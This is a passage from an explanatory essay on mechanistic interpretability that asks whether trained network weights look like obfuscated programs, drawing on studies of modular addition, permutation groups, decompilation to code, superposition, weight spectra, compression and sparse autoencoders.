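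Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the weights. The table of weights connecting the 512 neurons to the 113 possible answers is almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the table's overall size. When they measured the neurons' activations along the ten matching directions, they got cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained more than 90% of the variance in each direction.

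They then ran ablations, which are experiments that delete or replace part of a network and measure how much worse it performs.

| Change to the network | Loss on the task |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each using sines and cosines of one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete every component of the final scores that does not belong to the five frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
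| Delete the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Deleting everything the explanation leaves out slightly improves the network, presumably because the deleted parts were mostly remnants of memorised answers. This is very different from what one would expect of an obfuscated program, because the intermediate quantities are meaningful, appear in the middle of the computation as well as at its ends, and have the predicted effect when removed.

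The result also extends beyond one small transformer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, which had learned modular addition with pictures of the numbers.

### A different algorithm for the same task

Other networks add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and varied how they used attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. With ordinary attention, they found the method above, which they call the clock. When they made attention independent of the input, the network still placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

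The average lies inside the circle, and its direction from the centre still reveals the sum, up to a sign that the network has to correct for. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza, because the network in effect works out which slice the average falls in. It has a weakness when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formula for the scores includes this weakness as an extra factor:

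|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. It answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

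A researcher who already knew about the clock could easily have accepted 75% as a decent fit and attributed the rest to noise. Researchers therefore have to check an explanation on each new network, even when the task is the same. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some that used more complicated procedures in which the numbers didn't form circles.

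McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, the pizza and the methods of multi-layer perceptrons are versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Only 10 meets both conditions. In the networks, each neuron gives less precise information, because it is active only when the answer lies in a certain stretch of the circle for its frequency. Several frequencies together leave only one possible answer. They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of p, and the numbers they counted in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

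Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail an explanation should include. At either level of detail, the explanation is short and people can find it, so the variety is weak evidence that trained weights resemble obfuscated programs.

### Competing explanations of networks that combine permutations

The next task led to a disagreement. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. These rearrangements, called permutations, form the group S₅ under this rule for combining them. A network for this task takes two permutations x and y and must output the permutation that results from doing y first and then x.

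In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks with one hidden layer convert each of the two permutations into a small matrix, multiply the matrices and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. This generalises the clock, since rotations of a circle can also be written as matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and reported a different algorithm, in which the neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of permutations such as all those that send object 2 to place 1. They described their networks as completely reverse-engineered.

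Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Their own explanation is easiest to follow for the simplest kind of network circuit they found. It uses five numbers, a₁ to a₅, one for each place, and has a neuron for every pair of places (i, j). That neuron computes

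relu(a_s − a_t),

where s is the place that x sends to i, and t is the place to which y sends j. The neuron's outgoing weights lower the scores of all answers that send j to i, relative to the other answers.

Suppose y sends 2 to 4 and x sends 4 to 1, so the correct answer sends 2 to 1. For the neuron with i = 1 and j = 2, both s and t are 4, so the difference is zero and the neuron stays inactive. The same happens for every pair that matches the correct answer, so the correct answer never loses any score. Every wrong answer differs from the correct one somewhere, and as long as the five numbers are all different, at least one active neuron lowers its score.

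In this explanation, the cosets are the sets of answers that send j to i. The matrices appear because the network represents the five places as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation's matrix rearranges these vectors.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and checked whether their explanation was complete enough to guarantee each network's accuracy from its weights. The guaranteed accuracy was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks, and they got no guarantee for the rest. In many of the networks without a guarantee, numbers that should have been the same for all neurons differed, or some pairs of places had no neuron. The coset explanation alone gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks.

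Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset explanation, but on a network to which that explanation could not apply. The results again seemed to support it. Interventions can therefore seem to confirm an explanation that is wrong or incomplete. The ablations on modular addition are harder to pass by accident because they removed everything that wasn't part of the explanation.

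This history supports a weaker conclusion than the one usually drawn from modular addition. Researchers made steady progress, with each explanation building on earlier ones, as one would expect if networks are complicated but not obfuscated. But it took three attempts to explain about half of a set of networks with one hidden layer, and one of the earlier explanations had been presented as complete.

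### Turning networks into code automatically

People found all of these explanations by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the work in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS, takes a trained network and writes a Python program that does the same thing. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

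MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights, which Michaud and colleagues say typically look random at this stage. Many sets of weights give the same outputs, because one can stretch, rotate or mix the coordinates of the hidden state and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. Training starts from random weights, so it reaches a more or less random one of these sets. MIPS uses standard linear algebra to choose a simpler one, much as an analyst can rescale the neurons of a disguised AND gate.

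Simplification can make the resulting program much easier to read. One network had learned to output the sum of the last five numbers in a list. Without simplification, MIPS produced a program full of lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190", with a starting value of 483 for one of the variables. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them up.

Next, MIPS looks for clusters in the hidden states. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. Finally, MIPS makes a table of how the bits or whole numbers change at each step and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces it. For binary addition, it recovered the method taught in school, in which the new carry is 1 whenever the two digits and the old carry add up to more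 than 1.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues wrote the list of tasks themselves and dropped any that their networks failed to learn. In many of the 30 failures, noise put only a few wrong entries into the table. Others occurred because the network stored a continuously varying quantity, while MIPS was designed for bits or whole numbers, as happened with the tasks of finding the most common number in a list.

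In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to small transformers they had trained in the normal way. RASP is a family of programming languages whose basic operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Their method first translates the entire network into a RASP program. The translation is exact if certain rescaling steps in the network behave linearly, but the program is usually far too long to read. The method then deletes every line that has little effect on the output and tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations.

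The first translation of one four-layer transformer, which finds the most frequent character in a string, would have had 16,201,616 lines, but pruning reduced it to three. The program counts how often each character occurs and outputs the one with the highest count. MIPS had failed on a very similar task, so that failure was probably due more to the limits of MIPS than to the network, although the two networks were of different types.

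The method worked only when the transformers could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. Where they could, it succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 artificial languages. It failed on the three algorithmic tasks and three languages where they could not. Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs, a looser standard than Michaud and colleagues' 100%.

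Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks which failed on longer inputs rely on complicated rules of thumb that no short program can express. If so, the networks' computation is irreducible in the sense used earlier, at least in this programming language. But nobody has ruled out that these networks have short explanations of another kind. The five languages on which the transformers did generalise but the method failed also remain unexplained. One known cause of failure is that the rescaling steps don't always behave linearly.

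Two other recent projects are further from ordinary training. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts Python programs from a transformer modified to make extraction easier. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI agents wrote a network's weights directly so that it would play the video game Breakout. Other agents then translated the network back into code without running it, and at least one translation matched the network in every game state. But the written network was unusually easy to read because only about 4% of its weights were in use. A comparable network that had learned by trial and error used nearly all of its weights, most of which were small, so the agents' success is not evidence that they could read a trained network equally well.

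### Codes that look scrambled

Even when a network works in an orderly way, its neurons can look disorderly. Olah and colleagues had noticed in InceptionV1 that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and they suggested superposition as the reason. A small example shows how a network can store three features in only two dimensions. Give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

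v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores a set of features by adding their vectors. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction, then applying ReLU. If only the first feature is active, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two values of −0.5 are interference from the overlapping directions. ReLU turns them into zero, which leaves the original feature values of 1, 0 and 0.

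If the first two features are both active at full strength, the stored vector is (½, √3/2) and the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU turns these into 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network outputs the right features at half their strength. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second only 0.4, the second feature's product is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU sets to 0, so the second feature is lost. If all three are active at full strength, their vectors cancel and every output is 0.

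The code is useful only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more features, because high-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions.

Each coordinate is confusing on its own. The first increases with one feature and decreases with the other two, and the second increases with one feature and decreases with another. But the features aren't hidden by a secret key. Anyone who knows the three directions can decode the activations with a few multiplications, and finding the directions is a statistical problem that gets easier with more data. This example doesn't show how well this approach works in large networks.

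The construction for pairwise ANDs in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows how a network can compute with such codes. It connects each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs, and the neuron becomes active if at least two of them are on. Averaging all the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair shows whether both are on. Other inputs sometimes activate some of those neurons, but averaging keeps the error small.

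Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for codes like this in networks trained by gradient descent. They mostly ignored the exact sizes of the weights and recorded only whether each was positive, negative or close to zero. Suppose a network has to detect when inputs 3 and 6 are both on. In the scheme they describe, both inputs have positive weights into the same few neurons, such as 4 and 10, and each of these neurons computes the AND separately. Neuron 10 might also help detect when inputs 2 and 4 are both on, so on its own it seems to respond to four unrelated inputs. The analyst can still separate the two computations by looking for inputs whose weights have the same pattern of signs across several neurons.

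With this method, Adler and colleagues recovered the complete computation of several small networks from the weights, without running them or training a second network to help. Most of the networks had one hidden layer and computed Boolean formulas, such as an OR of several ANDs. The patterns were much more common than expected by chance, and they emerged gradually from the random initial weights during training. The networks' accuracy broke down when the formulas became too long for the necessary codes to fit into the available neurons, which is good evidence that the networks depend on these codes. Results for deeper networks are still preliminary.

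Training doesn't always find the solution that theorists expect. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. The network had only 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Most weights are zero in the theoretical construction, but every neuron in Newgas's network had a substantial weight from every input. Each weight had one of two values, typically around 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible order.

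These weights look like the results of 100,000 tosses of a biased coin, but Newgas explained how they work. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to which of the two possible weights they give each input. The table shows the activation of a typical neuron in each class, with a bias of 0.05 and the other inputs ignored.

| Inputs that are on | A: both weights 0.1 | B₁: 0.1 and −0.25 | B₂: −0.25 and 0.1 | C: both weights −0.25 | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
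|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. The third active input adds noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each class. Each pair of inputs divides the neurons in a different way, so the same 1,000 neurons can compute the AND for all 4,950 pairs. Even when Newgas gave the network enough neurons for each pair to have its own, it still spread each computation over all of them.

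A list of these weights would be hard to compress because their order is random, but explaining them doesn't require the list, since almost any other random order would work equally well. Random-looking weights can therefore have a short explanation even in a network that nobody designed. The experiment was favourable in some ways, because the inputs were unrelated to each other and the final layer had a separate set of weights for every pair. When ten or more inputs were on at once, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs instead of computing their AND.

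### Were the tasks too easy to explain?

One objection is that researchers chose these tasks because they have neat solutions. Modular addition has an elegant description in terms of circles, and group theory had existed for at least a century before anyone trained a network on S₅. Recognising sarcasm or judging whether an essay is good may have no comparable solution, so explaining networks trained on the neat tasks might not help much in understanding networks that do these.

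Researchers can reply that they didn't know the algorithms in advance. Nanda and colleagues discovered that a trained network used sines and cosines by examining it. Nobody had described the pizza algorithm before Zhong and colleagues found it, and Newgas's network did something different from what theory suggested. This is a good answer to the suspicion that researchers only saw what they were looking for, but it doesn't show that other tasks would be equally easy to explain.

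Tasks with short solutions are the right place to look for obfuscation. If a task has no short solution, a network that performs it is more likely to be irreducible, so a failure to explain the network would reveal little about obfuscation. Modular addition has a short solution, and one could also build an obfuscated program that computes it. Ordinary training could in principle have produced something like that program, but it didn't in these experiments.

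Researchers still had an advantage they would lack elsewhere, because they knew the relevant mathematics and could guess what a wave in the weights was for once they noticed it. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) use only the rules of a group to calculate, before training, which part of the space of possible input representations a network will come to use. For S₅, they predict one of two equally good regions, each with 16 of the 120 available dimensions.

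Jeong and colleagues then trained twenty networks without interfering. After training, the typical network had about 90% of its input representation, measured by squared size, in the predicted region, compared with 13% for random weights. When they confined a network to the region from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150. They made the prediction before training, so they can't have fitted it to the results. However, eight of the twenty networks solved the task with only 33% to 58% of their representation in the region.

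The prediction also depends on the network receiving the group's elements in a plain form. If another network processes them first, the predicted region is no better than a random one. For tasks without this kind of algebra, the prediction can't be calculated at all. These results are evidence that training can leave an algorithm visible to someone who knows the right mathematics, but they don't show what an analyst without that knowledge would see.

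The networks were also very small and mostly trained with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not generalise on modular addition without weight decay or something similar, and that weight decay removed the memorised answers once the general method had formed. It would presumably also remove much of the redundant padding that obfuscation needs. It is harder to determine whether training favours simple programs more generally.

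Some mechanisms found in small networks also appear in large language models. One of the programs that Huang and colleagues recovered copies a string by finding an earlier occurrence of the current character and outputting the character that followed it. Other researchers have found the same mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program of this kind, because its training data are so varied, but they consider it plausible that it contains short programs for particular tasks.

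## Random-looking weights

Researchers could explain the small networks described so far because they could inspect almost every weight. A large language model has billions of weights, too many to inspect this way. Researchers can still compute statistics on them, and by several simple measures the weights look like random numbers. This might suggest that training scrambles what it learns, much as an obfuscator would, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much structure the measures can miss.

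### The histogram

Language models keep most of their weights in matrices, which are tables with thousands of rows and columns. In *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, Si, Jiang and Shen (2025) plotted the weights of nine models that handle text, images or both. Almost every histogram was symmetrical around zero and closely resembled a Gaussian (the standard bell curve).

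To check the fit, Si and colleagues discarded weights more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculated the kurtosis of the rest, which measures how heavy the tails are. Eight models averaged between 3.02 and 3.33, and the ninth, LLaVA-NeXT, averaged 2.83. The team compared these figures with 3, the value for a Gaussian, and concluded that the weights are truly Gaussian. But cutting off a Gaussian at three standard deviations lowers its kurtosis to about 2.83, so only LLaVA-NeXT matches. In the other eight, 0.49% to 0.82% of the weights lay beyond the cut-off, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

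In other measurements, the weights are also nearly Gaussian but include more large values than a Gaussian would produce. *Spectra* (2024) reports good Gaussian fits in language models with 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters. *Learning from Students* (2024) finds that, for most of the models it covers, a Gaussian fits less well than Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails.

A histogram doesn't show how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the entries of a matrix would leave its histogram unchanged, but the network would stop working. Si and colleagues nevertheless argue that the weights are independent of each other, like noise, citing an experiment in which they adapted a language model to eight tasks. They added a fixed matrix of random noise to each weight matrix and trained only the strength of the noise, a total of 72 numbers. The average score was 78.6, compared with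 71.7 when they trained only the output layer and 88.2 with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the whole network further on the new tasks. It is surprising that noise helped at all, but it improved the score less than half as much as fine-tuning did.

### A pattern hidden in noise

A better test looks at what a matrix does to its inputs. For any matrix, one can find a set of perpendicular input directions that it turns into perpendicular output directions, stretching each by some factor. These factors are the matrix's singular values, and the full list is its spectrum. For a large matrix of independent random numbers with m rows, n columns and standard deviation σ, where m is at least n, nearly all singular values lie between

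σ(√m − √n) and σ(√m + √n).

The Marchenko–Pastur law approximately describes the distribution of the singular values of a large m × n matrix whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Nearly all of these values lie between σ(√m − √n) and σ(√m + √n), where m ≥ n. With m = 4096, n = 1024 and σ = 0.02, the range runs from 0.02 × (64 − 32) = 0.64 to 0.02 × (64 + 32) = 1.92.

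Training might add a simple pattern to this noise, so that the layer responds to an input direction v by producing an output direction u. In a language model, v might represent "this text is in French" and u might raise the scores of French words. This pattern is the rank-one matrix θuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1 and θ is the pattern's strength. If θ = 2.5 and the pattern is spread evenly over the matrix, it changes a typical entry by 2.5/(64 × 32), or about 0.0012. The noise in each entry is about sixteen times as large, so the standard deviation of the entries rises by only 0.2% and the histogram looks the same as before.

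In the spectrum, however, the pattern is obvious, because its tiny contributions all line up. The largest singular value becomes

√((θ² + σ²m)(θ² + σ²n)) / θ = √(7.89 × 6.66) / 2.5 ≈ 2.90,

while the other 1,023 stay at or below about 1.92. An ordinary computer can find this outlier, and the directions u and v that go with it (approximately), within seconds.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* that an added pattern shifts the extreme singular values only if its strength exceeds a critical threshold. The threshold for this kind of noise is σ(mn)^(1/4), or about 0.91 in the example, so a pattern of strength 0.5 would leave a spectrum that looks like pure noise.

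The network could still use that pattern. When the input is v, the noise produces an output of length about 1.28 in a random direction, with only about 0.02 of it along u. The pattern contributes 0.5 along u, so a later layer that reads this direction receives a signal 25 times as strong as the noise. A researcher who guessed u and v could confirm the pattern with one short calculation, but the spectrum would not help them choose which directions to try.

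The noise range is only a rough guide for real networks, because their weights are not pure noise even away from the outliers. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the upper limit of this range to separate learned structure from noise in transformers. It estimates σ from the median squared singular value and describes the resulting threshold as approximate.

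### Outliers and heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the squared singular values of many trained networks' weight matrices with those predicted for noise. They retrained LeNet5, a 1990s network that reads handwritten digits, and examined a layer with 2,450 × 500 weights. The noise curve fitted most of the layer's 500 squared values very well, up to about 3.5. A few were well above the rest, the largest at about 25. This is much like the worked example, but with several patterns instead of one.

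Larger networks looked different. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the squared values trailed off gradually, and Martin and Mahoney found no clear boundary between noise and signal. They described the tail with a power law, in which the density of values around λ is proportional to λ^−α. With α = 3, doubling a threshold leaves a quarter as many values above it. They fitted such curves to 106 layers from image and language networks, and α was between 2 and 4 in more than 80% of them. They interpret these heavy tails as a sign of strong correlations among the weights at every scale. In a small image network, they changed the spectrum from noise-like to heavy-tailed by reducing only the number of examples per training step, from 500 to 2, and accuracy on new images improved along the way.

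In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) applied stricter statistical tests to eight layers, including some from AlexNet and VGG19 (another image classifier), and rejected a power law in six. They see the exponent as a convenient summary rather than a genuine property of the tail.

Thamm and colleagues also used tests that don't depend on the overall shape of the spectrum. Neighbouring singular values of a random matrix are rarely very close together, and theory predicts how often each gap size occurs. The gaps in the trained networks matched this prediction in every layer they tested. Theory also predicts that each singular direction of a random matrix has Gaussian entries. In most fully connected layers, only the directions with the largest singular values clearly failed this test. They concluded that most of a trained matrix is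 still random, and that the learned information may be concentrated in a few large singular values.

The dispute over power laws matters little to the question of obfuscation, because on either view training leaves visible structure at the top of the spectrum. The spectrum can be used to estimate how well a network performs, but it doesn't explain how the network works. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) derive a score from the singular values of a network's last layer. In its simplest form, the score depends on the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the squared values. It closely tracks test accuracy among image classifiers and among language models of the Pythia and Qwen3.5 families, and computing it requires no data.

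Shuffling a matrix's entries can test where its outliers come from, because it keeps the size of every entry but destroys their arrangement. An outlier that disappears must have come from the arrangement, as in the worked example, while one that survives must come from a few enormous entries. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), outliers that survive shuffling appear in small networks just as the networks' accuracy on new examples collapses, so they seem to be a sign of damage more than of useful learning.

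### Small singular values and useful noise

The same three physicists, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, later found that large singular values are not the only ones that matter. Their paper *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) examined three transformers: BERT, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. How far the weights deviated from noise depended on the type of matrix. The query matrices, which help a transformer decide which other words to draw on, had many large outliers, while the matrices that process the results of this step stayed close to noise.

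Several matrices also had outliers at the bottom of the spectrum. A non-square matrix of pure noise stretches every direction by at least some minimum (0.64 in the worked example). Training can push a direction below this minimum so that the layer largely ignores it, and ignoring the right directions may be as useful as responding to others. In one BERT matrix, the outlying directions at both ends had overlaps above 0.5 with the main directions in which the layer's activations vary. A random direction in the same 768-dimensional space would typically have a best overlap of around 0.12.

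Staats and colleagues then ranked the singular values in each matrix and deleted them a tenth at a time. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model chooses between. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. But in Pythia's feedforward layers, deleting the smallest tenth raised it more than deleting a tenth from the middle.

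The small singular values became more important after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues found that deleting the smallest tenth from BERT barely reduced its accuracy on yes-or-no questions if they fine-tuned the model afterwards, but reduced it sharply if they had fine-tuned it first. According to the later version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning. An analyst who discarded the small values as noise could therefore lose much of what the network learned during fine-tuning.

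Even weights that match noise perfectly can contain learned information. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" with random weights. A perfect student would end up with the teacher's weights, which would pass every test of randomness even though the student had learned every weight.

Thamm and colleagues also trained networks in a "lazy" way, by multiplying the final scores by a constant so that very small changes to the weights were enough. The spectrum of one such network's second hidden layer was almost exactly that of noise, yet the network classified 50.4% of new images correctly in a ten-way choice, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary one. When they subtracted the initial weights from the final ones, large singular values appeared in the difference. The initial weights work a bit like a key, since someone who has only the finished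 network doesn't know what to subtract. Developers could remove this obstacle by saving the initial weights.

A network can also depend on random weights that contain nothing learned. Staats and colleagues trained an image network while leaving its first two hidden layers at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained network of the same shape. They then deleted singular values from those two layers until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the partly random network did no better than guessing, because its later layers had learned to work with those particular random values. An account of this network could treat the first two layers as a random mixing of the input. For networks whose weights are all truly random, researchers can even deduce the average outputs.

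### Which bits can be compressed

Compression is another way to look for structure, because a compressor saves space by exploiting regularities. Many models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which gives the nearest power of two below the number) and seven for the fraction, or mantissa. For example, 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its exponent is −6 and its fraction bits approximate the 1.28.

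*70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the sign and fraction bits of language models are almost incompressible, while the eight exponent bits contain only about 2.6 bits of information. Each weight therefore contains about 10.6 bits of information, and in practice the paper's compression method shrinks models to roughly 70% of their size without changing any weights. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information in the exponents of versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and *To Compress or Not?* (2025) finds 2 to 3 bits per layer in language models and image generators.

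These savings are weak evidence of structure because noise would allow almost the same ones. *LCT* (2026) calculates that Gaussian noise in this format has 2.545 bits of information per exponent, compared with 2.58 to 2.70 for the weights of the language model Nemotron-H-8B. The exponents compress well because most weights are of similar size, so a few powers of two cover nearly all of them.

Those calculations consider each weight separately and would miss patterns that involve several weights. In *WaterSIC*, Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026) ran a slightly stronger test. They rounded 14 matrices from a small Llama model to about 2 bits per weight and ran two general-purpose compressors on them, which also look for repeated sequences. Encoding the rounded values based only on how often each occurred would take 1.96 to 1.99 bits per weight. The compressors used between 2.0 and 2.2, so they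 found no useful repetition.

Programs that look for repeated strings of bits are poor at finding mathematical structure. In the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues explained, the table connecting neurons to answers has 512 × 113 = 57,856 entries. Someone who recognises the ten sine and cosine patterns in the table can reproduce it almost perfectly with ten coefficients per neuron, or 5,120 numbers, but such a program would presumably find nothing.

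### Rounding and pruning

Models can shrink much further if small errors are acceptable. Lifar and colleagues rounded Llama and Qwen models to between 1 and 4 bits per weight, losing less quality than earlier methods at the same size. Nobody knows exactly how much precision a model needs. Lifar and colleagues cite one study that puts the most efficient level below 2 bits per weight and another that puts it slightly above 3. Estimates of how much a network can memorise also differ, with one at 2.2 bits per weight and another at 3.6.

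The worked example helps explain why networks tolerate so much rounding. Suppose we round every weight in that matrix to the nearest multiple of 0.0052, which takes about 4 bits per weight after compression. The typical error is 0.0015, larger than the 0.0012 that the pattern contributes to each entry. But the errors point in all directions and mostly cancel out. The largest singular value of the error matrix is only about 0.14, compared with a strength of 2.5 for the pattern. The pattern survives because it is spread across four million weights.

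Pruning, or deleting parts of a network, gives similar results. The fully trained image network kept most of its accuracy after losing the singular values that made up 80% of the total in two of its layers. The largest weights are also not always the important ones. Lifar and colleagues found a few rows with unusually large weights in two layers of Qwen3-8B, and setting them to zero raised perplexity by less than 0.01.

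This tolerance is some evidence that the weights are not the kind of obfuscated program that depends on exact values. It also shows that the last few bits of each weight contain no secret that the network needs for its normal work. But an 8-billion-parameter model still has 24 billion bits after rounding to 3 bits per weight. That leaves room for a large obfuscated program, provided the obfuscation is much more compact than today's cryptographic constructions.

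### Obfuscated programs that tolerate damage

Besides taking a majority vote among several copies, engineers could make an obfuscated program robust by correcting errors at every gate. Suppose someone has turned an obfuscated Boolean circuit into a ReLU network, with a few neurons for each gate. After every gate, they add two neurons that compute

clean(z) = relu(2z − 0.5) − relu(2z − 1.5).

This function turns anything below 0.25 into exactly 0 and anything above 0.75 into exactly 1. If rounding the weights makes a gate output 0.9 instead of 1, the next gate still receives a 1. Rounding also affects the weights of the cleaning neurons, but if every weight in the network is wrong by up to 1%, the errors stay small and do not build up from layer to layer. To survive larger random errors or deleted neurons, the network could carry many copies of each bit and average them before cleaning. This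 would make the network bigger without changing what it computes.

Adding these neurons doesn't weaken the obfuscation, because an attacker who had the original obfuscated circuit could add them mechanically, without understanding the circuit. If the attacker could learn a secret from the robust version, they could also learn it from the original. A network of this kind could pass a rounding or pruning test and still be obfuscated.

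### Reading appearances in both directions

The same network would not look random. Its weights would take only a handful of values, such as 1, −1, 2 and −2, and most would be zero. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and each gate reads two of them, 99.8% of a gate's incoming weights are zero. Recording which two inputs it reads takes about 20 bits, while storing the full row of weights in BF16 takes 16,000. A histogram of the weights would show a few spikes, and an ordinary compressor would greatly shrink the file. By these measures the network would seem far more orderly than any language model, even though nobody could work out what its wiring was for.

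It is equally easy to make the opposite mistake and take random-looking weights as a sign of obfuscation. The weights of Newgas's network for computing ANDs looked like the results of coin tosses, but its method fits in a small table. The matrix in the worked example is almost entirely noise, but a sentence is enough to describe what it has learned. A researcher therefore learns almost nothing about whether a network is obfuscated by seeing that its weights are tidy or have a Gaussian histogram.

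Outliers in the spectrum are more useful because each has an input direction and an output direction. Researchers can check whether these directions represent anything recognisable and whether changing the activations along them has the expected effect.

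## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

A matrix's singular directions are perpendicular, so they cannot match overlapping features. To find such features, researchers look at activations instead of weights. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For language models the sum is never exact. Researchers sometimes call the remainder dark matter, and it is a natural place to look for computation that nobody can read.

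### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the activations at one point in a language model while it processes one token (a word or part of a word). In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, x is a list of 2,304 numbers. The encoder turns x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x:

z = relu(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction among the activations, and together the columns form the dictionary. A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B might have 73,728 entries, or 32 for every number in x. The code gives the strength of each entry. Training adjusts both sets of weights and biases to make this loss small on average:

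‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active entry, which keeps most of the code at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK, for example, has no penalty term and keeps only the k largest numbers in the code, with k often around 64.

The loss doesn't require the dictionary's entries to match the network's features, though researchers hope they will. Even entries that match exactly can leave an error. Suppose the dictionary contains just the three directions from the earlier example of features stored in a plane. When two features are equally active, an encoder that reads them as in that example gives each half its true strength. The reconstruction is then half as long as it should be, so the squared error is a quarter of the original squared length.

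### Two measures of error

Explained variance compares the error with the amount by which the activations vary:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

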